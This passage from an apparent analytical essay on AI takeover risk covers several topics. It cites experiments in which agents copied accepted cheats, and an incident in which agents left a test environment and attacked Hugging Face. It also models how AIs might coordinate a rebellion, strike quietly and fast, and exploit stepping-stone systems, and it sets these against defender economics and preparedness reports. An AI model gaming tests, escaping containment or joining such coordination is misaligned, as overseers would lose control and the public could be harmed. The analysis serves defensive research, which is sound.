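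- The habit didn't last well. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, by 70% to 32%. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These experiments show that a forbidden behaviour can spread through a large group of agents without anyone breaking into them or changing their weights, and that testing a model alone can badly underestimate how often it will misbehave among other agents. This supports one part of the case for correlated failure, but it is weak evidence about whether agents would seize power. The agents were trying to pass a test set in their instructions, faced no penalty for cheating, and could see from the record how to do it. An agent that joined a failed takeover could expect people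 to shut it down or retrain it. To want to join, it would also need a goal that made power worth having after its task had ended, and the experiments didn't give the agents such a goal.

Nearly all the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on a single kind of task, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. It is still unknown how often a first cheat would appear in ordinary work, or whether more serious violations would spread the same way.

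### Would the AIs cooperate?

Sceptics object that AIs would face the same difficulties as human conspirators. Similar training doesn't guarantee cooperation, since people have similar brains and upbringings and still fight one another. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and reading them may be no easier for another AI than reading a brain scan is for a person, which weakens the argument that AIs could trust each other's promises by reading each other's code. Even copies might end up on different sides. If someone copied one scientist a billion times and put the copies to work around the world, many might become loyal to the people they worked with.

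Different developers' models have even less reason to cooperate. Two AIs that each want to control everything are rivals, even if both want to escape human oversight, and either could gain by reporting the other. People would also have an unusually strong reason to unite against a takeover, because it would be bad for nearly all of them, whereas a civil war usually has human winners.

One reply is that powerful groups have often cooperated against weaker ones despite hating each other. Rival colonial powers made deals over territory without including its inhabitants, partly because they dealt with each other far more often than with the people they ruled. AIs could likewise exchange thousands of messages in the time a person takes to read one. Another reply is that AIs might not need to cooperate much, since the Spanish conquistadors fought among themselves while they conquered the Aztec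 and Inca empires. But the Aztecs and Incas had not made the conquistadors and could not switch them off, so the comparison fits only after people have lost the ability to switch AIs off.

Christiano replies that AIs could rebel together without friendship or negotiation. They would be in the same coordination game as officers during a coup, where each might join only if it expected the others to. General obedience and general rebellion would both be stable, and a shock such as a war could move the AIs from one to the other. The easier a joint takeover would be, the smaller the shock needed.

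The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of riots shows how sensitive a group's behavior can be to its members' thresholds for joining in. Applied to AI, the model could describe 100 systems, each of which rebels once a certain number of others have.

- If those numbers run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first system rebels alone, which sets off the second, and eventually all 100 rebel.
- If the second system needs two others instead of one, only the first ever rebels.
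- If all 100 are copies that each need 30 others, none rebels by itself. A fault that makes ten misbehave changes nothing, but one that makes 30 misbehave brings in the other 70.

Identical systems might therefore withstand small disturbances well and then all fail in a large one. A long record of isolated, harmless failures would not rule this out.

The evidence on informers is mixed. None of OpenAI's agents reported the July attack to a person, but Claude Opus 5.5 always reported the faulty test. If ten systems know about a plot and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the plot stays secret 11% of the time. If the ten are copies that all make the same decision, it stays secret 80% of the time. A mixture of models from different developers is therefore valuable, but the honest model may not always come from the same developer. Vaid notes that in another 2026 study, an earlier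 Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

### Losing control without a takeover attempt

People might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers, and rulers need soldiers and police who will obey. As AI becomes better and cheaper at each job, companies and governments replace people one decision at a time. Each replacement may be sensible, but together they remove the reasons these systems serve people.

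Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one part of society might not be able to correct failures in the others. Wealth buys political influence and shapes culture, and culture affects how people vote and spend. If AI systems come to produce most of the wealth and most of what people read and watch, voters will find it harder to use the state to reverse the change. *What failure looks like* describes a similar slow scenario, in which AI pursues whatever people can easily measure. For instance, police forces might reduce complaints by hiding crimes. In this scenario, most people may never agree that something has gone badly wrong.

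The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two paths to an existential catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). On the "decisive" path, the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" path, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

In her example, set in 2040, years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, cybercrime and unemployment have left people poor and distrustful. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

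Whether a target is decisive can depend on how much damage other systems have already suffered. Power grids might seem decisive to an observer who saw only the final attack, but a less damaged society might have repaired them, as organisations recovered from the CrowdStrike failure of 2024.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. This explains well how a collapse could become global, but less well why it would be permanent, since the world economy recovered from the pandemic. A collapse is also a takeover only if AI systems end up controlling what remains. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is closer to a takeover, because the institutions keep working while people lose their influence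 over them.

Critics doubt that people would let either process continue unchecked. Jedlička (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026) argues that both accounts include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the processes down. He expects protest movements, political conflict and large differences in how fast countries adopt AI. People who feel that a machine is limiting their freedom may resist it for that reason alone. The mere expectation of superhuman AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

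This is a serious objection to any scenario in which people do nothing for decades, and history supports Jedlička's view. But resistance can fail. Jedlička accepts that authorities might suppress it and so strengthen the existing order, that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that an AI might attempt a takeover whatever the public thinks.

### Does gradual loss belong on the "many" side?

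*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, puts gradual loss of control among those that involve many agents and have no single defining event. By that standard, gradual loss of control belongs on the "many systems" side of the question. If people kept real control of a few powerful states, they could probably win back the rest, so humanity would have to lose control of a great deal before the loss became permanent.

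The need to control many systems protects people much less when they hand those systems over voluntarily than when an AI has to break in. An AI that has to break into ten institutions may fail at one and raise the alarm, but a voluntary handover involves no failed attempt for anyone to notice.

An institution that people still control may also become less useful as they lose control of the others. Suppose one country requires human decisions throughout its economy and government, and so grows three percentage points more slowly each year than a rival of the same size. After about 24 years, the rival's economy is twice as large and can afford a much bigger automated army. The first country hasn't lost control of anything, but it may have to copy its rival or accept its demands. Keeping control of one essential system can be enough to prevent a takeover by break-ins, but to prevent a gradual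 loss of control, people would have to keep that system while everything around it changed, or persuade their rivals to slow down too.

The result counts as a takeover only if people didn't want it and can't reverse it. They may not find out whether they can reverse it until they give an order that the AI systems have reason to refuse.

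## How does the answer change what defenders must protect?

Defenders can't secure every government office, company and power station against a capable AI, so they have to choose what to protect. The best choice depends heavily on how many systems the AI needs. In the example with 20 systems, the AI has an independent 20% chance of breaching each one. The table gives its chance of a takeover when defenders completely secure some of the systems, starting with the decisive ones if they know which those are. The last column is for a stronger AI with a 50% chance of breaching each system, because the weaker one nearly always fails when it needs ten, even if none are secured.

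| Systems secured | Any one of 20 is enough | Any one of 3 known targets is enough | AI needs 10 of 20 | Stronger AI needs 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 48.8% | 0.26% | 58.8% |
| 1 | 98.6% | 36.0% | 0.16% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 0 | 0.05% | 31.5% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| 11 | 86.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 20.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If compromising any one of the 20 systems is enough for a takeover, securing the first lowers the AI's chance by only 0.3 percentage points, while securing the last lowers it by 20. Protecting half the systems therefore achieves very little. If the AI needs three known targets, securing those three removes the danger, and work on the other 17 is wasted. If it needs any ten systems, each one that defenders secure makes its task harder, and securing 11 rules out a takeover because only nine remain.

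The coverage burden is the share of systems that defenders must secure to keep the chance of takeover low. It is largest when an AI needs to capture only one of many systems, and smaller when it needs to capture many. To keep the stronger AI's chance below 5%, defenders would have to secure all 20 systems if any one were enough, three if there were three known targets, and seven if the AI needed ten.

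Since no real system is completely secure, it is also worth asking how reliable each defence has to be. To keep the chance of takeover at 5%, defenders could allow the AI this chance of breaching each system:

- about 0.26%, or 1 in 390, if any one of the 20 is enough
- 1.7% if there are three decisive systems
- 30% if the AI needs ten.

If compromising any one of 10,000 systems were enough for a takeover, the figure would be about 1 in 195,000. All 10,000 systems would have to meet that standard, which few organisations could achieve against a capable attacker.

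### Contests between an attacker and a defender

The table uses a fixed chance of the AI compromising each system, but in a real conflict both sides decide where to put their effort. Economists have studied such contests for decades.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished two ways a community's safety can depend on its members' efforts. In the weakest-link case, the smallest effort decides the result, as when the lowest dike around an island determines whether everyone's land floods. In the best-shot case, only the largest effort counts. Defenders face the weakest-link case if an AI needs to compromise only one of many systems, whichever it is, and the best-shot case if it needs all of them, because then a single institution that holds out is enough to stop it.

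Hirshleifer found that people are less likely to neglect their share of the work in the weakest-link case, since nobody else can make up for it. He thought this might explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters. The temptation to rely on others is stronger in the best-shot case, so although that case is the easiest to defend, every institution may hope that another will withstand the attack.

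Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied an attacker who needs to win on only one front against a defender who must hold them all. The defender is at a considerable disadvantage even with an advantage on each front. With many fronts, the defender can expect to gain nothing from the conflict, and it sometimes surrenders without any effort.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, model a defender that must hold every front. Each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total effort spent there, and the fronts are independent. With n fronts, the defender is sure to fight only if it values success at least n − 1 times as much as the attacker does. With 20 fronts, that ratio is 19, and even at that ratio the defender holds each front with probability 95% and all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If both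 sides value success equally, the defender fights only one time in 19 and holds all 20 fronts about 2% of the time.

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, analysed a more general contest in which some targets are decisive alone and others matter only as a group. In their model, whichever side commits more force to a target always wins it. The defender's exposure is

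(number of targets that are each enough alone) + (1/n for every group of n targets that must all fall)

This gives an exposure of 20 if compromising any one of 20 systems is enough for takeover, 3 if there are three decisive systems, and 1/20 if the AI needs all 20. If both sides value success equally, the defender leaves everything unprotected 95% of the time when the exposure is 20 and 67% of the time when it is 3. When the exposure is 1/20, the attacker launches no attack 95% of the time.

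The formula also applies to the invented country with three routes of four institutions each. Its exposure is 3/4, which doubles to 1½ if control of the army command alone is enough for a takeover.

A real government is unlikely to leave its country undefended because a model predicts poor odds, and people have an enormous amount to lose in a takeover. But an AI might be able to attack very cheaply, and in this model, cutting the cost of an attacker's forces to a tenth has the same effect as making the attacker value success ten times as highly. The percentages therefore mean little for AI, but the ranking of the three cases should be more reliable because it agrees with the simpler calculation in the table.

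The model also predicts that the attacker will strike unpredictably and in one place. If taking any one target is enough, the attacker picks one at random. If every target in a group must fall, the attacker has to strike them all, while the defender needs to guard only one, as long as the attacker doesn't know which.

Kovenock and colleagues tested the weakest-link contest on 96 university students, with four targets. When the side with more force always won a target, students playing the attacker mostly behaved as predicted and attacked at most one. When chance played a larger part, the optimal strategy in theory was to attack all four, but students did so less than a quarter of the time. More than half the time, they still attacked no more than one. Human attackers seem to concentrate their effort naturally when one success is enough. An AI that can run thousands of copies of itself has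 less reason to concentrate its effort, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried many approaches at once.

Defenders can reduce the burden of protecting many systems by paying for one defence that covers them all. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, call this an infrastructure investment, and give the example of a command centre that strengthens an army everywhere it fights. With 20 targets, such a defence is worth buying if it costs less than 20 times the price of the same protection for one target. Software that finds and repairs flaws automatically might be an example. But a shared defence can fail everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike's security software did in 2024.

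### Stepping stones

A short list of decisive targets is much less useful if an AI can reach those targets through systems that aren't on the list. In July 2026, for example, agents reached OpenAI's research computers through a software store that nobody would have listed as a decisive target.

Suppose an AI has only a 2% chance of breaking directly into a well-defended military command. It could also go through any of 17 minor systems, such as those of suppliers and contractors. It has a 20% chance of breaching each of these, and each one it breaches gives it a 5% chance of finding a way into the command. Its overall chance of getting in is then

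1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.05)¹⁷ = 17.4%

which is almost nine times the chance of a direct break-in.

- Completely securing nine of the 17 minor systems would lower this to 9.6%.
- Leaving all 17 as they are, but making each connection to the command ten times harder to exploit, would lower it to 3.7%.

Defenders may be able to protect a decisive target by cutting or guarding its connections, without protecting everything connected to it. They can do this only if they know what the connections are. Mythos 5 got into a security company through a package it had aimed at a fictional company, and a map of the real company's suppliers might not have included that route.

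Defenders can sometimes also redesign the connections between systems. Kovenock and Roberson (2017) describe earlier work by the economists Goyal and Vigier on attacks that spread through a network like a computer virus. Under some conditions, the best design connects every system to a single hub and puts all the protection there. This design takes fewer resources to defend, but it creates a decisive target, so it suits a defender who is confident that the hub can withstand an attack. A government worried about an AI of unknown ability has little reason to be confident of that.

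### Not knowing which targets are decisive

The calculation for three decisive systems assumes that defenders know which three they are. If they don't know and choose which systems to protect at random, the AI's chance of success falls much more slowly from its starting point of 48.8%.

- Securing three systems at random lowers it to 42.9% on average.
- Securing ten at random lowers it to 27.2%.
- Only securing all 20 is sure to lower it to zero.

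Defenders who can't identify the decisive systems are therefore nearly as badly off as those who face an AI that needs any one of the 20. Research into which systems are decisive can be worth more than additional security because, in this example, defenders who identified the three wouldn't have to secure the other 17.

The list may also change faster than defenders can revise it, for example as armed forces adopt autonomous weapons. Publishing the list, or visibly acting on it, can show attackers where the weak points are. Kovenock and Roberson (2017) mention a study of this problem by political scientist Robert Powell, in which a defender who knows its own weak points wants to strengthen them but fears that doing so will reveal them to the attacker.

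Another approach is to confine an AI at its source, which *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* contrasts with hardening the world's infrastructure against it. Hardening has a great advantage if it works, because it would also protect people from a hostile state, a company trying to seize power or a dangerous model that anyone can download. But it has to cover everything an AI might use, while confinement has to work only at the places that run the most capable models. There are few such places now, but there will be more as the technology spreads, and a failure at any one of them could be enough for a takeover.

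Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about hardening. He draws on RAND work that bases security on physical and mathematical limits even a superintelligence couldn't get around. For example, an autonomous machine's hardware might reject any command without the right cryptographic key. An AI would then have to rely more on methods that could easily fail or give it away, such as persuading the people who held the keys.

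### Protecting many systems from one flaw

When an AI needs many systems, protecting some of them works only if it also protects them against any weakness that all the systems share. Suppose an AI needs ten of 20 systems, and there is a 10% chance that a single flaw opens all 20. Its chance of taking over is 10.2%. If defenders make 11 systems completely secure against ordinary break-ins but leave them exposed to the flaw, that chance falls only to 10.0%. If they also remove the flaw from those 11, perhaps by replacing a model that all 20 use, the chance falls to zero.

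A government could therefore spend heavily on securing its separate institutions and gain almost nothing. In this example, it would do better to find 11 institutions that can work without the common model, much as a ruler guards against coups by keeping a second army with its own chain of command.

### Time to respond

If a takeover needs several steps, defenders may be able to respond between them as well as prepare before the attack. They could change passwords, disconnect computers or warn other institutions. A single decisive breach with immediate effects would leave them no time to respond.

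However, the number of steps matters less than the time they take. If people could stop the attack at any moment with equal probability, and took R hours on average to do so, an AI that needed T hours would finish first with probability

e^(−T/R)

where e is about 2.718. Hugging Face shut out the agents that attacked it within three days, so 72 hours is a reasonable value for R.

- An AI that needs ten steps of a day each finishes first 3.6% of the time.
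- If each step takes an hour, it finishes first 87% of the time.

An AI as fast as the agents at Hugging Face, which gained administrator access in less than 13 hours, would finish before a three-day response about 83% of the time. The model also favors defenders by assuming that there is something to notice from the beginning. An AI that prepared quietly for months and then struck everywhere within an hour would leave defenders very little time, however many institutions it needed.

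In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents. Perrow argued that when a complex system's parts are tightly coupled, people have too little time or spare capacity to understand a failure, let alone stop it. Jackson expects AI agents to make this worse because they act so quickly inside already complex systems. He thinks the ability to withstand and recover from disruption will matter more as failures spread more easily.

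For accidents, Gruetzemacher favours automatic circuit-breakers that act before any person has to decide, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. Against an AI that deliberately resists, he prefers a planned series of increasingly drastic steps. These begin with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, continue with shutting down networks and data centres, and end with cutting off electricity and factories. The last step would do catastrophic damage, so he would use it only to prevent something worse. Defenders would also have to remove the AI before restoring services, since it might have left dormant copies of itself on many devices.

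### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Time to respond helps only if people can decide how to use it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise that explored this problem. Beginning in spring 2025, RAND ran four two-hour sessions over about two months, each with a different group playing the president's top national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, including several very senior ones, and the rest were analysts.

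In the first half, a huge cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators have confirmed that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

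Participants could agree on a few measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They wanted to strengthen the defences of essential infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres the attackers might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Once they knew the attackers were AI agents, every group thought it vital to cooperate with other countries, including China.

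They had much more trouble with the decisions that depended on information they lacked.

- Before they knew who was responsible, they couldn't settle on a broader response. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If an AI had, it should work closely with China to stop the AI from spreading. It would be very hard to do both.
- They didn't know which systems to unplug first. For want of anything better, they started from the government's general list of critical infrastructure sectors.
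- They doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown at all, because private companies, some of them foreign, make and run most of the machines.
- Every group wanted to attack the AI agents, but none knew how best to do it. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using weapons that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.
- Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

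One group also realised that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that any coordinated response would rely on.

The exercise is useful evidence about defenders, but not about whether AI agents could mount such an attack, because RAND's scenario assumed that the agents had already spread. Participants most wanted to know who was attacking and which systems mattered most. Defenders need the same information to tell whether an attack depends on a few decisive targets or many compromised systems. Experienced officials couldn't work out either during the crisis, so somebody would have to do much of that work beforehand.

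### How much preparation exists

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that in July 2025 governments and companies had no common way to analyse the risk of losing control of AI and didn't agree on the best warning signs. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. There were no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

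The last of these gaps was visible a year later, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue despite a security alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A rule requiring staff to halt any test whose agents had left their isolated environment might have prevented the attack, but only if staff recognised that the agents had left.

Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write detailed plans for escalating an alarm and practise them regularly. They want governments to consider making companies report serious incidents, to protect whistleblowers and to track large amounts of computing power. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The response-time model has the same problem, since defenders who start late may have no time left.

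Some governments have begun to prepare. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. The think tank CNAS (2025) judged the US government's AI Action Plan an ambitious but high-level foundation that left open who had the authority to act. "Loss of control" also appears in a California law and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that policymakers lacked a shared understanding of the term.

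Gruetzemacher argues that governments should also prepare for the damage their own response would cause. Cutting power or networks to stop an AI could interrupt food deliveries, medicine and life-support equipment. If leaders expect that to kill huge numbers of people, they may hesitate until it is too late. Food reserves, secure supplies of medicine and backup power would make a shutdown easier to order, and therefore a more believable threat to an AI considering a takeover. These supplies would be useful however many targets the AI needed, so governments could start building them up before settling which systems are decisive.
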